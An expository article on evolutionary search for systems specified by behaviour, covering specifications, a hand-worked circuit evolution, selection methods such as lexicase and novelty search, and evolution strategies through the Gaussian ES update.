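# Evolutionary Search for AI Systems Specified by Their Behaviour

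## Behavioural specifications and the evolutionary search loop

Evolutionary search is a family of methods for building programs, circuits or neural networks by trial and selection. A computer generates a population of candidates, then repeatedly runs them, scores their behaviour, drops the poor ones and makes altered copies of the good ones. The designer states what the finished system must do and leaves its inner workings open. Researchers have produced logic circuits, robot gaits and concurrent algorithms this way, and more recently have set the weights of language models with billions of parameters.

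The methods began as separate lines of work. In Berlin in the 1960s, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel improved physical shapes by making small random changes and keeping the ones that measured better. Their work became evolution strategies, which perturb a vector of numbers. John Holland, at the University of Michigan, developed the genetic algorithm, which works on populations of bit strings and also recombines parts of two parents. His book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* appeared in 1975. Researchers later began to evolve programs as well. Dang, Kalkreuth and Opris (2026), in *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in Evolving Boolean Functions*, credit Cramer and Dickmanns with early attempts to evolve programs by genetic algorithm, and John Koza with the tree-based form, written as LISP expressions, that made genetic programming widely known.

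*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) states that evolution can happen in any medium where replication, variation and selection occur together. In a computer, replication means copying a data structure, and variation means randomly changing the copy. For selection, the researcher in most engineering work decides in advance what counts as better, and a procedure applies that standard to every candidate, which is closer to horse breeding than to natural selection.

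### What the designer writes down

A behavioural specification states what a system must do, but not how. This excludes some things that people also call specifications. *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017) includes traces and partial programs among the ways to express a user's intent. A trace gives the steps a program should take on some input, and a partial program has holes for a machine to fill, so both constrain how the program works. A slow but correct program can serve as a behavioural specification for a fast one, as long as the fast one only has to match its outputs.

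A search also needs an evaluator, a procedure that runs a candidate and returns its test results or a score, called its fitness.

The most familiar specification is a set of input-output examples. *Behavioral Program Synthesis*, by Krawiec, Swan and O'Reilly, describes genetic programming as generating programs and testing them on such examples, with the number of passed tests as the default fitness. Examples are easy to write, but many different programs can fit the same ones. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, infers a text transformation from a few examples. Gulwani and colleagues point out that its program space may hold millions of programs that fit the single example of "John Smith" becoming "Smith, J.", and most of those are not what the user had in mind.

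When there is no list of right answers, the designer can supply a numerical score. In Lehman and colleagues' example, the score for a legged robot might be the distance it walks before it falls. The designer can use this score to rank any two robots, but it does not define when a robot is good enough, so the designer must also decide when to stop the search.

A third possibility is a formal condition, a logical statement about every run of the system. Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, evolved mutual-exclusion algorithms, which let two processes share a resource without ever using it at the same time. They wrote the specification in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must always or eventually hold. The required properties included that the two processes are never in the critical section together and that a process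 waiting to enter eventually does. Their evaluator was a model checker, which examines the possible executions of a finite system. An ordinary model checker returns only yes or no, which gives a search little guidance, so Katz and Peled graded each property on four levels, from "no execution satisfies it" to "all executions do". Starting from 150 random programs, with at most 2,000 rounds per run, the method found an algorithm similar to Dekker's, one of the classic solutions. Their fitness also included a small penalty for length, which is strictly a preference about the program's text rather than its behaviour.

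Finally, a person can do the evaluating. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) describes systems in which a human replaces the fitness function by picking the parents of the next generation, and traces most of these systems back to Richard Dawkins's Blind Watchmaker program. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes the website Picbreeder, where users pick the images they like from 15 candidates and the computer breeds the next generation from those. Users don't have to know beforehand what they are looking for, and having no target seems to matter. The same paper reports that Woolley and Stanley could not get Picbreeder's algorithm to rediscover its users' skull and butterfly images when they made those images the explicit target. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replicates Picbreeder with vision-language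 models in place of the human users.

### Two generations by hand

For example, a circuit with three inputs, a, b and c, might be required to output 1 when at least two of them are 1. Its specification is a truth table of eight rows. The required outputs for inputs 000 to 111, in counting order, are 00010111. A candidate's fitness can be defined as the number of rows it gets wrong, so 0 is perfect and 8 is the worst possible. *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (Hu, Ochoa and Banzhaf, 2022) scores its three-input programs the same way.

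The genotype is the stored description that mutation changes, and the encoding is the rule that turns it into a working system. Here the genotype is a list of nine symbols that fill the blanks in a fixed pattern, (input op input) op ((input op input) op input). Each input is a, b or c, and each operator is AND, OR, NAND (AND with its output inverted) or NOR (OR with its output inverted). A mutation replaces one symbol. The pattern allows 3⁵ × 4⁴ = 62,208 genotypes.

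The run starts with four random formulas. In each round, the two best survive and each produces one mutated copy. If a copy ties with its parent, the copy takes precedence.

| Round | Candidate | Formula | Outputs | Wrong rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | (a AND b) AND ((c OR b) AND c) | 00000001 | 3 |
| Start | B | (b OR c) NAND ((a OR a) AND b) | 11111100 | 6 |
| Start | C | (a OR b) OR ((b AND c) AND a) | 00111111 | 2 |
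| Start | D | (c NOR a) OR ((a AND b) NAND c) | 11111110 | 5 |
| Generation 1 | A1, copy of A | (a AND b) OR ((c OR b) AND c) | 01010111 | 1 |
| Generation 1 | C1, copy of C | (a OR b) OR ((b AND c) AND b) | 00111111 | 2 |
| Generation 2 | A2, copy of A1 | (a AND b) OR ((a OR b) AND c) | 00010111 | 0 |
| Generation 2 | C2, copy of C1 | (a OR b) NOR ((b AND c) AND b) | 11000000 | 6 |

B and D drop out at once. The copy of A, A1, has OR in place of the central AND, which reduces the number of wrong rows from three to one. The copy of C, C1, differs from its parent only in the last letter, and this change affects no output; geneticists call such a mutation neutral. A1 and C1 go on to the next round. The copy of C1 is much worse than its parent, but changing one letter of A1 produces a correct circuit, A2, and the run stops.

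C was the best of the four starting formulas, but the solution did not descend from it. A rule that kept only the best candidate would have discarded the solution's ancestor, which is one reason selection rules have their own section.

The mutations in the table are hand-picked. Each formula has 22 neighbours that differ from it by one symbol, and a real run would try many useless ones between the useful steps. When Hu and colleagues sampled single mutations in their own system, about 73.8 per cent left the computed function unchanged, and most of the others altered only a few rows. Neutral changes are still useful because they make other mutations possible. Dang and colleagues studied a one-parent, one-child version of the loop that builds the AND of n inputs out of D gates. Their upper bound on the expected number of evaluations is proportional to nD⁵ if the child must beat its parent,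 and to nD⁴ if a tie is enough. Comparing upper bounds does not prove that accepting ties speeds up the search, but their experiments also showed a speed-up.

Many versions of the loop add crossover, which makes a new genotype from parts of two parents, but Katz and Peled did not use it.

### Neighbouring methods

Random search also draws candidates and scores them, but no draw depends on an earlier score. The system of Hu and colleagues illustrates how inefficient this can be. It encodes three-input functions as programs of six instructions, which makes 6.4 × 10¹³ possible programs for only 256 functions. They drew one billion programs at random. About 109 million computed the constant FALSE, while 3,130, or one in about 320,000, computed function 20 (true when c is true and exactly one of a and b is). In a small demonstration, they then started three mutation walks of 50 steps each from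 programs that were wrong on all eight rows of the truth table, and two reached function 20. Three walks are too few to measure the difference reliably, and the step count may leave out rejected mutants, but random search probably needs to try at least hundreds of times as many programs.

The advantage depends on a score that improves before the task is complete. Dang and colleagues prove results for one case where this happens and one where it does not. In the first, a circuit of AND gates must compute the AND of n inputs. A circuit that uses only i of them is wrong on 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ − 1 rows of the truth table, so connecting each further input cuts the error by at least half, and the search finishes in polynomial time. In the second, a circuit of XOR gates must compute the exclusive OR (XOR) of the inputs, which is true when an odd number of them are true. With fewer than twice as many gates as inputs,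 the search almost certainly needs exponential time. The score is little help here because a circuit that combines all the inputs but one is wrong on exactly half of the rows, the same as a circuit that combines only two.

An enumerative synthesiser goes through the programs of a language in some order and checks each against the specification. It would be a better tool than evolutionary search for the majority circuit above, because a computer can check all 62,208 formulas in a moment. Enumeration would also show if none of them worked, which an evolutionary run cannot do. Enumeration becomes difficult when the space is large. Gulwani and colleagues estimated that the best program optimiser of their day could explore a space of 10⁷⁹ programs, while the space containing an expert implementation of MD5, a standard hash function, has 10⁵⁹⁴³.

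An evolutionary run visits only a tiny fraction of such a space, but that is sometimes enough. Farheen, Boroda and colleagues (2026), in *How many mutations does it take to evolve a new function?*, randomly rewired networks of NAND gates until a network that computed NAND of two inputs computed AND instead. The number of possible networks with N gates grows roughly as Nᴺ, but the average number of mutations needed grew only about in proportion to N, over sizes from 5 to 1,000 gates. However, two inputs allow only 16 functions, so the task stayed easy as the space grew, and the result does not show that the same would hold for hard functions.

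The same specification can drive quite different searches. *Using Program Synthesis for Program Analysis* (2015) passes one formal specification to several candidate generators. One is a bounded model checker, which treats the search as a logical problem. Another is genetic programming, where a candidate's fitness is the number of test inputs on which it meets the specification.

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward, overlaps with evolutionary search because policies, the rules that pick an action in each state, can be evolved. Most reinforcement learning learns after every action. Evolutionary search instead judges the whole policy at the end of a run, so a bad action in one state affects the search only through the total reward. *Evolutionary Algorithms* (artint.info) calls this a very wasteful use of experience, and illustrates the size of the search space with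 a small game that has 250 states, 4 actions and about 10¹⁵⁰ policies.

Supervised learning refers to a kind of feedback, in which the system is given the correct outputs for given inputs. The term does not specify how the system changes in response, so evolutionary search can be used on a supervised problem, as it was for the majority circuit.

### The contrast with gradient training

Evolved systems and the neural networks that dominate current AI are both specified by their behaviour. A gradient-trained model, whose weights are set by backpropagation, also starts from data and a score. For a language model, the basic training target is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. This target specifies behaviour because nobody writes down what any particular weight should do.

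Backpropagation and evolutionary search need different information about the system. If a system has parameters x and score f(x), backpropagation computes the gradient ∇f(x), the rate at which the score changes with each parameter, by applying the chain rule backwards through every operation between the parameters and the score. Each of those operations must have a usable derivative. An evolutionary method needs only the value f(x). The majority circuit has no gradient to compute, because a gate cannot change gradually from AND to OR and the number of wrong rows changes in whole units, but an evolutionary method can still mutate the circuit and count the wrong rows. Gradient methods can get around some of these limits. A designer can replace logic gates with smooth approximations, and policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning accept a reward that they cannot differentiate, although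 they still differentiate the network that chooses the actions.

This freedom comes with a loss of information. One backward pass yields a number for every parameter, while one evaluation usually yields a single number for the whole system. Krawiec and colleagues think that this badly affects genetic programming. Their example is the 6-bit multiplexer, a standard test circuit with 64 rows in its truth table. Candidates can produce 2⁶⁴ different output columns, but conventional fitness reduces each column to a number from 0 to 64.

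An evolutionary search can use a specification normally paired with gradient-based training. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used an evolution strategy to train a small language model from scratch on next-token prediction, with populations of up to 1,048,576. The model was a recurrent network that computes only with 8-bit integers, which makes backpropagation awkward. It reached 3.40 bits per byte on test text, where lower is better; a Transformer with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, trained by backpropagation, reached 3.58. Both figures are weak compared with those of full-sized language models. The two systems also differ in architecture, arithmetic and training method, so the result is not evidence that evolution is the better training method.

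### What a passing system leaves open

A candidate that passes every test can still be the wrong function. For Boolean functions one can count how many wrong functions remain. A function of n inputs has a truth table of 2ⁿ rows, and k distinct tests fix k of them. Each remaining row can be 0 or 1, so the number of functions that pass is

2^(2ⁿ − k).

With three inputs and all eight rows of the truth table tested, exactly one function passes. With ten inputs there are 1,024 rows. Testing 1,000 of them covers almost 98 per cent of the table but leaves 24 rows untested, so 2²⁴ functions, about 16.8 million, still pass. With twenty inputs, the number of functions that pass tests on a million rows has more than 14,000 digits.

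The formula counts every function that the tests permit and treats them all alike, which no actual search does. Any further narrowing has to come from the encoding or from the search's biases. The encoding may rule out most functions. For example, AND gates alone can compute only 1,023 functions of ten inputs, one for each non-empty choice of inputs to combine. Among the functions an encoding allows, some turn up far more often than others. In the billion random programs of Hu and colleagues, functions that need more instructions were much rarer than simple ones. This bias helps if the intended function is simple. Dang and colleagues evolved AND functions on samples of the truth table rather than all of it, and the results still generalised well. But their only gate was AND, which built much of the answer into the encoding.

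Even a complete truth table does not determine the mechanism. The evolved circuit (a AND b) OR ((a OR b) AND c) gives the same eight outputs as (a OR b) AND ((a AND b) OR c), which fits the same pattern but uses different intermediate steps. In the six-instruction system, an average of 250 billion programs compute each function. Further tests can correct a wrong function, but they cannot distinguish between these mechanisms, because systems with identical outputs get the same result on every test.

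Neural networks show the same thing on a larger scale. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took a network that Picbreeder's users had evolved to draw a skull and trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the identical picture. These networks turn a pixel's coordinates into its colour, so the activity of each internal neuron can be displayed as an image and compared across networks. Kumar and colleagues found that the networks differed radically inside. The evolved network was far more orderly, with separate features of the picture under separate control, while the trained ones were tangled and redundant. They call the setting a toy domain and do not attribute the disorder to gradient descent alone. The evolved network's architecture had developed through the free choices of many people, while the trained networks had a fixed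 architecture and a single target. Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms with a single fixed objective to produce much the same disorder.

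## Selection: how test results decide what survives

The majority circuit evolved under a selection rule that kept the two best formulas and added a mutated copy of each. Other rules could have produced a different outcome from the same scores. Selection rules differ mainly in selection pressure, the degree to which better candidates leave more offspring than worse ones. With no pressure, every candidate is equally likely to become a parent, so the scores have no effect. With maximum pressure, only the best candidate reproduces.

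### The common rules in a population of five

Truncation selection ranks the population, keeps a fixed share from the top and lets the survivors breed equally. Tournament selection draws a few candidates at random and makes the best of them a parent. Rank selection bases each candidate's chance of becoming a parent on its place in the ranking, while fitness-proportionate selection makes that chance proportional to its score.

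The table gives each program's chance of becoming the next parent. The tournaments draw with replacement, so the same program can be drawn more than once in a tournament. The rank rule uses weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Program | Tests passed | Truncation (best two) | Tournament of 2 | Tournament of 3 | Rank | Fitness-proportionate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 50% | 36% | 48.8% | 33.3% | 60% |
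| 2 | 20 | 50% | 28% | 29.6% | 26.7% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 18 | 0% | 20% | 15.2% | 20% | 11.3% |
| 4 | 14 | 0% | 12% | 5.6% | 13.3% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 12 | 0% | 4% | 0.8% | 6.7% | 7.5% |

Program 1 passed almost five times as many tests as program 2, but only fitness-proportionate selection depends on the size of that gap. The other rules would give the same percentages if program 1 had passed 21 tests. Tournaments are popular partly because a single number, the tournament size, controls the selection pressure.

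Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019), in *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, quote a general formula for tournaments. In a population of P candidates with no ties, the candidate of rank i wins a tournament of size t with probability

p(i) = ((P − i + 1)ᵗ − (P − i)ᵗ) / Pᵗ.

In a population of 1,000 programs with tournaments of seven, the top tenth supplies about 52 per cent of the parents, and the bottom half less than 0.8 per cent. The single best program wins only about 7 selections in 1,000, but its advantage compounds. If offspring were exact copies of one parent, the best program's descendants would make up about 5 per cent of the population after two generations, 29 per cent after three and 91 per cent after four.

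Many systems add elitism, passing the best candidates unchanged into the next generation so that a harmful mutation cannot destroy the best result so far. The majority run was elitist because parents competed with their offspring for the two places.

### How little one choice conveys

If a search generates N candidates and each is equally likely to be the best, learning which one is best provides log₂ N bits of information, or about 5.6 bits for N = 50. This is the maximum, because the result would be more predictable on average if some candidates were more likely to win than others. Doubling the population to 100 doubles the amount of evaluation needed and adds one bit.

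The majority circuit has 62,208 possible formulas. Two successive best-of-50 choices can distinguish at most 2,500 cases, and three can distinguish up to 125,000. Reliably singling out one formula therefore takes at least three choices, even with ideally chosen candidates, and the candidates produced by random mutation are far from ideal.

Other selection rules can pass on more information. A choice of 25 survivors out of 50 carries up to 47 bits, and a complete ranking of the 50 carries up to 214. But the evaluator usually has much more information than a ranking conveys. On the multiplexer of the previous section, the list of rows a program gets right can hold 64 bits, while the number of those rows can hold only about 6.

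Krawiec and colleagues call this loss the evaluation bottleneck. For some problems, the evaluator can give only a single number. In program synthesis, though, the evaluator has already run every test separately, and the individual results are lost only because the convention is to add them up.

### The objective and the search driver

The total score often leaves out information that a search needs. Two programs that pass different halves of the tests have the same total, so selection treats them as equal, although together they pass every test. Tests also differ in difficulty. Krawiec and colleagues argue that evolution tends to produce programs that pass the easy tests first, and that these programs may be dead ends, where every small change lowers the score.

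In *Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection*, Helmuth, Spector and Matheson (2014) tried to evolve a program for the factorial function, using the inputs 1 to 10. The factorial of 10 is 3,628,800, so errors on the large inputs would far outweigh the rest. In some runs they rescaled every error to lie between 0 and 1 to prevent this. Many of those runs got stuck, filling up with programs whose single instruction did nothing. Such a program returns its input, which is correct for 1 and 2, and most random programs scored no better.

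A program's total score can also fail to reflect partial progress. For example, a program can find the median of a list by sorting it and taking the middle element. If it sorts correctly but returns the wrong element, it may fail nearly every test, and selection will probably discard it along with its sorting routine.

Krawiec and colleagues conclude that defining success should be separate from choosing parents. The objective determines whether a finished program is acceptable. A search driver is a measure for choosing parents, and it only has to favour better programs, perhaps weakly. A correct program need not even get the best score on it, because the system can check correctness separately. A search driver therefore differs from a surrogate fitness, which approximates the objective with less computation.

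PANGEA records the intermediate values that a program computes on each test, then trains a decision tree to predict the correct output from those values. If a small tree predicts well, the program has computed something relevant, even if its final answer is wrong. The tree's size and error can therefore both serve as search drivers. A later version also stores the pieces of program whose values the tree uses, and lets mutation insert them elsewhere.

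Krawiec and colleagues compared six configurations by success rate on 35 benchmarks. The full version of PANGEA, which reuses stored pieces of code, had an average rank of 2.43 (1 is best). Conventional genetic programming ranked 3.86 with the same population of 100, and 3.10 with a population ten times larger. Two reduced versions of PANGEA, one of them without the stored pieces, ranked 3.36 and 3.43. The new drivers seem to help, but much of the gain came from reusing code rather than from better selection.

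### Lexicase selection

Lexicase selection needs no decision tree. It keeps the ordinary test results apart and uses them one at a time. To choose one parent, the algorithm does the following:

1. It puts the whole population in a pool and shuffles the tests into a random order.
2. It takes the next test and discards every candidate that does worse on it than the best candidate still in the pool.
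3. It repeats step 2 until one candidate remains, which becomes the parent. If the tests run out first, it picks one of the remaining candidates at random.

Selecting each new parent starts with a new shuffle of the tests. In the table below, the entries under the four tests are errors, so 0 means a correct answer.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Total error | Chance, tournament of 2 | Chance, lexicase |
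|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 44% | 0% |
| Q | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 6% | 33% |
| R | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 | 13 | 31% | 42% |
| S | 5 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 17 | 19% | 25% |

Suppose the shuffle puts test 1 first and test 3 second. On test 1, Q and R are correct, so P and S drop out. On test 3, Q has no error and R has an error of 7, so Q becomes the parent. The algorithm never uses tests 2 and 4, where Q is the worst of the four. If test 4 had come second, R would have won. An order that begins with test 2 selects R immediately, one that begins with test 3 selects Q, and one that begins with test 4 selects S. Over all 24 orders, R wins 10 times, Q 8 times and S 6 times.

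P has the lowest total error but never wins, because it is not the best on any test. If small errors are acceptable, P may still be the best program here. But in what Helmuth, Spector and Matheson call uncompromising problems, a solution must do as well as possible on every test, so an exact answer on half the tests may be a better starting point than four near misses. A variant called ε-lexicase, which suits tasks with continuous errors, keeps every candidate within a tolerance ε of the best, and with a tolerance of 2 it would select P every time.

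In 2014 experiments by Helmuth and colleagues, lexicase selection outperformed tournament selection on three tasks. When the task was to evolve a circuit that multiplies two 3-bit numbers, lexicase found a correct program in all 100 runs, while tournaments of five different sizes never found one. On the factorial task, lexicase succeeded in 51 of 100 runs and ordinary tournaments in none. On the third task, counting the characters, words and lines in a file, lexicase succeeded in only 11 of 200 runs and the other methods in none.

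A year later, Helmuth and Spector (2015) made a broader comparison in *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite*. They collected 29 exercises like those in introductory programming courses and ran each selection method 100 times on each one. A run succeeded only if its program passed both the training tests and a withheld set. Lexicase solved 22 of the exercises at least once. Tournaments solved 13, as did implicit fitness sharing, a tournament method that gives more credit for tests that few other candidates pass. On an exercise that required replacing spaces with line breaks, lexicase succeeded 51 times and tournaments 8 times. But fitness sharing did better at printing the smallest of four numbers, succeeding 98 times to lexicase's 81. Better selection also did not make up for gaps in the training tests. On one exercise, lexicase produced 14 programs that passed every training test, and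 all 14 failed the withheld tests.

Later work mostly confirmed the ranking for this kind of task. *Benchmarking Parent Selection for Program Synthesis by Genetic Programming* (Helmuth and Abdelhady, 2020) ranked 21 selection methods by success rate, and lexicase and its variants took the first ten places. Ordinary lexicase had an average rank of 6.2 and ordinary tournaments 15.2, while choosing parents at random came last at 18.9. Down-sampled lexicase came first at 2.2. It uses only a random part of the tests in each generation and puts the saved computation into running more generations.

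Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector suspected that the method works because the important parents are specialists like Q, which are excellent on some tests but have a high total error. An earlier run had suggested this. Its final generation contained 45 correct programs, all children of one parent. Both that parent and its own parent had been in the worst quarter of their generations by total error.

An experiment on eight of the benchmark exercises tested the idea by removing the candidates with the worst totals before selection, in steps from 10 to 90 per cent of the population. On all eight, lexicase found fewer solutions as more candidates were removed. Tournaments showed no significant trend on any of them, as the formula predicts, because they hardly ever choose such candidates. The experiment is slightly indirect because it removes every candidate with a poor total, whether or not it excels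 at anything. But lexicase can only choose a candidate that is among the best on at least one test, so the poor scorers it had been using must have been specialists of some kind.

In the 2014 experiments, a generation took about twice as long with lexicase as with tournaments on the smaller tasks, and at least six times as long on the multiplier, which used a population of 5,000. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) reports that lexicase has no settings of its own but still depends on hidden ones, such as the population size and the number of generations.

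Results from the neighbouring field of symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits numerical data, also seriously challenge lexicase. *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (Geiger, Briesch and colleagues, 2025) applied to tournaments the down-sampling that had improved lexicase, using only a tenth of the training cases in each generation. On two of the three synthetic problems, plain tournaments did clearly worse than ε-lexicase, but down-sampled tournaments matched it with a tenth of the evaluations. They also ran considerably faster than lexicase. On four real data sets, the two methods again performed similarly. Down-sampling raised the diversity of the tournament populations almost to the level of lexicase, perhaps because a small random set of cases allows different specialists to be selected in each generation.

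This suggests that much of the benefit comes from varying the tests that decide each selection, and lexicase is one of several ways to do that. It doesn't overturn the results on program synthesis, because only a perfect program counts there, while in regression a formula like P that is slightly wrong everywhere can be a fine answer.

### Deceptive objectives and novelty search

All of these rules still favour candidates that do well on the tests. This fails when the objective is deceptive, meaning that candidates on the way to a solution score worse than candidates that lead nowhere. Unlike the score of the exclusive-OR circuits, which gave the search almost no direction, a deceptive score leads it the wrong way. For example, a robot in a maze may have to move away from the goal to get around a wall. If the score is the remaining distance to the goal, selection favours robots that press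 against the wall.

Woolley (2012) makes the general point that a search with an objective relies on the intermediate steps looking more and more like the final result, which they often don't. The failed attempt to rediscover Picbreeder's images is one piece of evidence for this.

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, proposed to leave the objective out of selection altogether. Novelty search rewards a candidate for behaving differently from the others. The designer chooses a description of behaviour and a way to measure the distance between two descriptions. The novelty of a candidate x is then its average distance to its k nearest neighbours, μ₁ to μₖ, among the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours:

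ρ(x) = (1/k) × (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)).

If k is 2 and the nearest behaviours lie at distances 1 and 3, the novelty is their average, 2. The objective is used only to stop the search when a candidate succeeds. Without the archive, the population could drift back to behaviours it had already tried.

Lehman and Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) describes at length the best-known test of novelty search, a maze experiment. A neural network steered a simulated wheeled robot that could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The networks were evolved with the same algorithm under two different scores. Goal-based search rewarded the robot for ending close to the goal, while novelty search rewarded it for ending far from where other robots had ended. Both always succeeded on a maze of medium difficulty, though goal-based search needed about three times as many evaluations.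 On a hard maze with dead ends close to the goal, novelty search succeeded in 39 runs out of 40. Goal-based search succeeded in 3, no better than selecting parents at random, which succeeded in 4. Novelty search also did significantly better at making a simulated two-legged robot walk.

However, the maze suits the method unusually well, because two coordinates describe each behaviour and the walls limit where a robot can end up. Once the search has reached the dead ends, the remaining new places include those along the route to the goal.

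### Large behaviour spaces and the quality-diversity reply

Without those limits, a candidate can be new in endless useless ways. *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty*, a student project, raises this objection for mazes without outer walls, where a robot can always find novelty by driving further away. Combining novelty with distance to the goal was more efficient in its experiments than using either alone. The problem is worse for programs, because a program that should print a particular text can print a practically unlimited number of wrong ones. In Helmuth and Abdelhady's comparison, novelty search had an average rank of 18.8, almost the same as choosing parents at random. A combination of novelty and lexicase had an average rank of 6.6, slightly behind lexicase alone.

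Novelty alone is too weak a guide, so the usual remedy is a quality-diversity method, which also uses the objective, but only to compare candidates that behave alike. The standard example is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune described in 2015. The designer picks a few features and divides their possible values into a grid. For walking robots, the features might be height and weight, and the objective might be speed. Each cell then holds the fastest robot found so far with that build. The algorithm picks an occupied cell at random, mutates a copy of its robot, and measures the new robot's height, weight and speed. It puts the new robot in the cell that matches its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. A tall, slow robot can survive alongside a short, fast one because the two never compete, and the tall robot's descendants may later be faster than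 both.

The grid also limits how many ways a system can count as new. Two features with ten divisions each make only 100 cells. But ten such features would make ten billion, so the designer must choose a few carefully. If a promising intermediate step falls in the same cell as a higher-scoring dead end, MAP-Elites discards it, as a tournament probably would. The method therefore answers the objection only where someone knows which differences are worth preserving.

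Island populations preserve diversity without any description of behaviour. The designer splits the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange a few candidates. A strong candidate can take over its own island within a few generations, as in the calculation for tournaments of seven, but the other islands have time to develop different candidates before its descendants arrive. AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves programs with a language model, combines islands with descriptions of behaviour in its archives.

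Neither greedy selection nor a MAP-Elites archive guarantees an escape from a dead end. Xu, De Loera and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on an open geometry problem in *RadonBench*. The task is to place 11 points with whole-number coordinates in three dimensions so that a certain kind of overlap never occurs, and the score counts the remaining overlaps. A greedy search that accepted only strict improvements reached one overlap in 27 of 1,000 starts and never reached zero. Such a search cannot cross a stretch where the score stays level or temporarily gets worse. Program evolution with an island-based MAP-Elites archive can keep candidates on such a stretch, but it also got no lower than one overlap. Nobody knows whether an arrangement with zero overlaps exists, so both methods may have missed zero because it is impossible, rather than because of how they select candidates.

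## Mutating parameters: evolution strategies

When the genotype is a list of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, a mutation can change each number by any amount, whereas replacing AND with OR in a logic circuit is a single change. If the changes are too small, the search makes little progress, and if they are too large, nearly every child is worse than its parent. Evolution strategies differ mostly in how they choose the size and direction of their mutations.

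### The (1+1) strategy and the one-fifth rule

The simplest evolution strategy has one parent and one child, hence the name (1+1). The parent is a vector θ of n numbers. In each round the algorithm makes a child θ + σε, where ε is a vector of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The step size σ sets the typical change in each number. The child replaces the parent if it scores at least as well.

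Suppose that the score depends only on the distance to a single best point, which lies at distance R from the parent. The mutation has a squared length of about σ²n, so the child's squared distance from the best point is about

R² − 2Rσz + σ²n,

where z is the part of ε that points towards the best point. The child is therefore better only if z exceeds σn/(2R). With 100 parameters and a distance of 3, a step size of 0.005 succeeds about 47 per cent of the time, but each success gains very little. A step size of 0.5 practically never succeeds. In between, a step size of 0.05 succeeds about 20 per cent of the time.

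Rechenberg's one-fifth rule uses this success rate to set σ. If more than a fifth of recent children beat their parents, the steps are too short and σ should grow; if fewer do, it should shrink. Rechenberg calculated the ideal success rate for two simple landscapes, about 27 per cent for one and 18 per cent for the other, and one fifth is a compromise between them. The rule is commonly applied by multiplying σ by 1.5 after a success and dividing it by the fourth root of 1.5, about 1.11, after a failure, so that one success and four failures leave σ unchanged. As the parent gets closer to the best point, successes become rarer and the rule shortens the steps.

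The rule works badly on a narrow ridge. Most mutations land off the ridge, so σ shrinks until the search can only take tiny steps along it, even though long steps in the right direction would succeed.

### How CMA-ES learns a shape

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), developed by Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier, solves the ridge problem by learning which directions to take long steps in. It draws mutations from a normal distribution whose covariance matrix C holds the variance of each number and how much each pair of numbers varies together. If C is the identity matrix, the mutations form a round cloud. Other matrices can stretch the cloud into an ellipse at any angle.

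In each round the algorithm draws candidates m + σyᵢ around a mean m, ranks them by score and keeps the best few. It gives these weights wᵢ that add up to 1, with the largest weight for the best candidate. The mean then moves to

m + σ Σ wᵢyᵢ,

and the matrix becomes

(1 − c₁ − c₂)C + c₁ppᵀ + c₂ Σ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ.

The constants c₁ and c₂ are small, so the old shape fades slowly. The matrix yyᵀ adds variance along y, which makes mutations like the successful ones more likely. The vector p is a fading sum of the mean's recent moves. Moves in the same direction add up in p and stretch the cloud in that direction, while opposite moves cancel out.

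For example, let C be the identity matrix in two dimensions and let the only surviving mutation be y = (2, 1). With no p term and an unrealistically large c₂ of 0.5, the new matrix has rows (2.5, 1) and (1, 1). The variance along y rises from 1 to 3, and the variance at right angles to it falls from 1 to 0.5.

CMA-ES sets the overall step size separately. It keeps a second fading sum s of the mean's moves, corrected for the shape of the cloud, and compares its length with the average length χ that it would have if selection were random:

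σ ← σ × exp(k(‖s‖/χ − 1)),

where k is a small constant. A path longer than χ means that successive steps agree, so the search could cover the same ground in fewer, longer steps.

The matrix has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries. For a network with 3.3 million weights, which is small by current standards, that is about 5.4 trillion numbers, or more than 20 terabytes. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) describe CMA-ES as extremely successful in low to medium dimensions. For their own networks, they used a simpler method that moves only the centre of a round cloud of fixed size. Much of the recent literature calls this version simply ES, and the following paragraphs use the name in the same way.

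### Deriving the Gaussian update

Let f(x) be the score of a parameter vector x. ES does not maximise f(θ) itself but the average score of a cloud of vectors around θ:

J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)],

where ε is standard normal noise. To find out how J changes with θ, write x for θ + σε and turn the average into an integral:

J(θ) = ∫ f(x) p(x) dx, where p(x) is proportional to exp(−‖x − θ‖²/(2σ²)).

In this form θ appears only in the density p, and not in f(x). The derivative of p(x) with respect to θ is p(x)(x − θ)/σ², and x − θ equals σε, so

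∇J(θ) = ∫ f(x) p(x) (x − θ)/σ² dx = (1/σ) E[f(θ + σε) ε].

A computer cannot average over all possible noise, so it draws N perturbations and uses

(1/σN) Σ f(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ.

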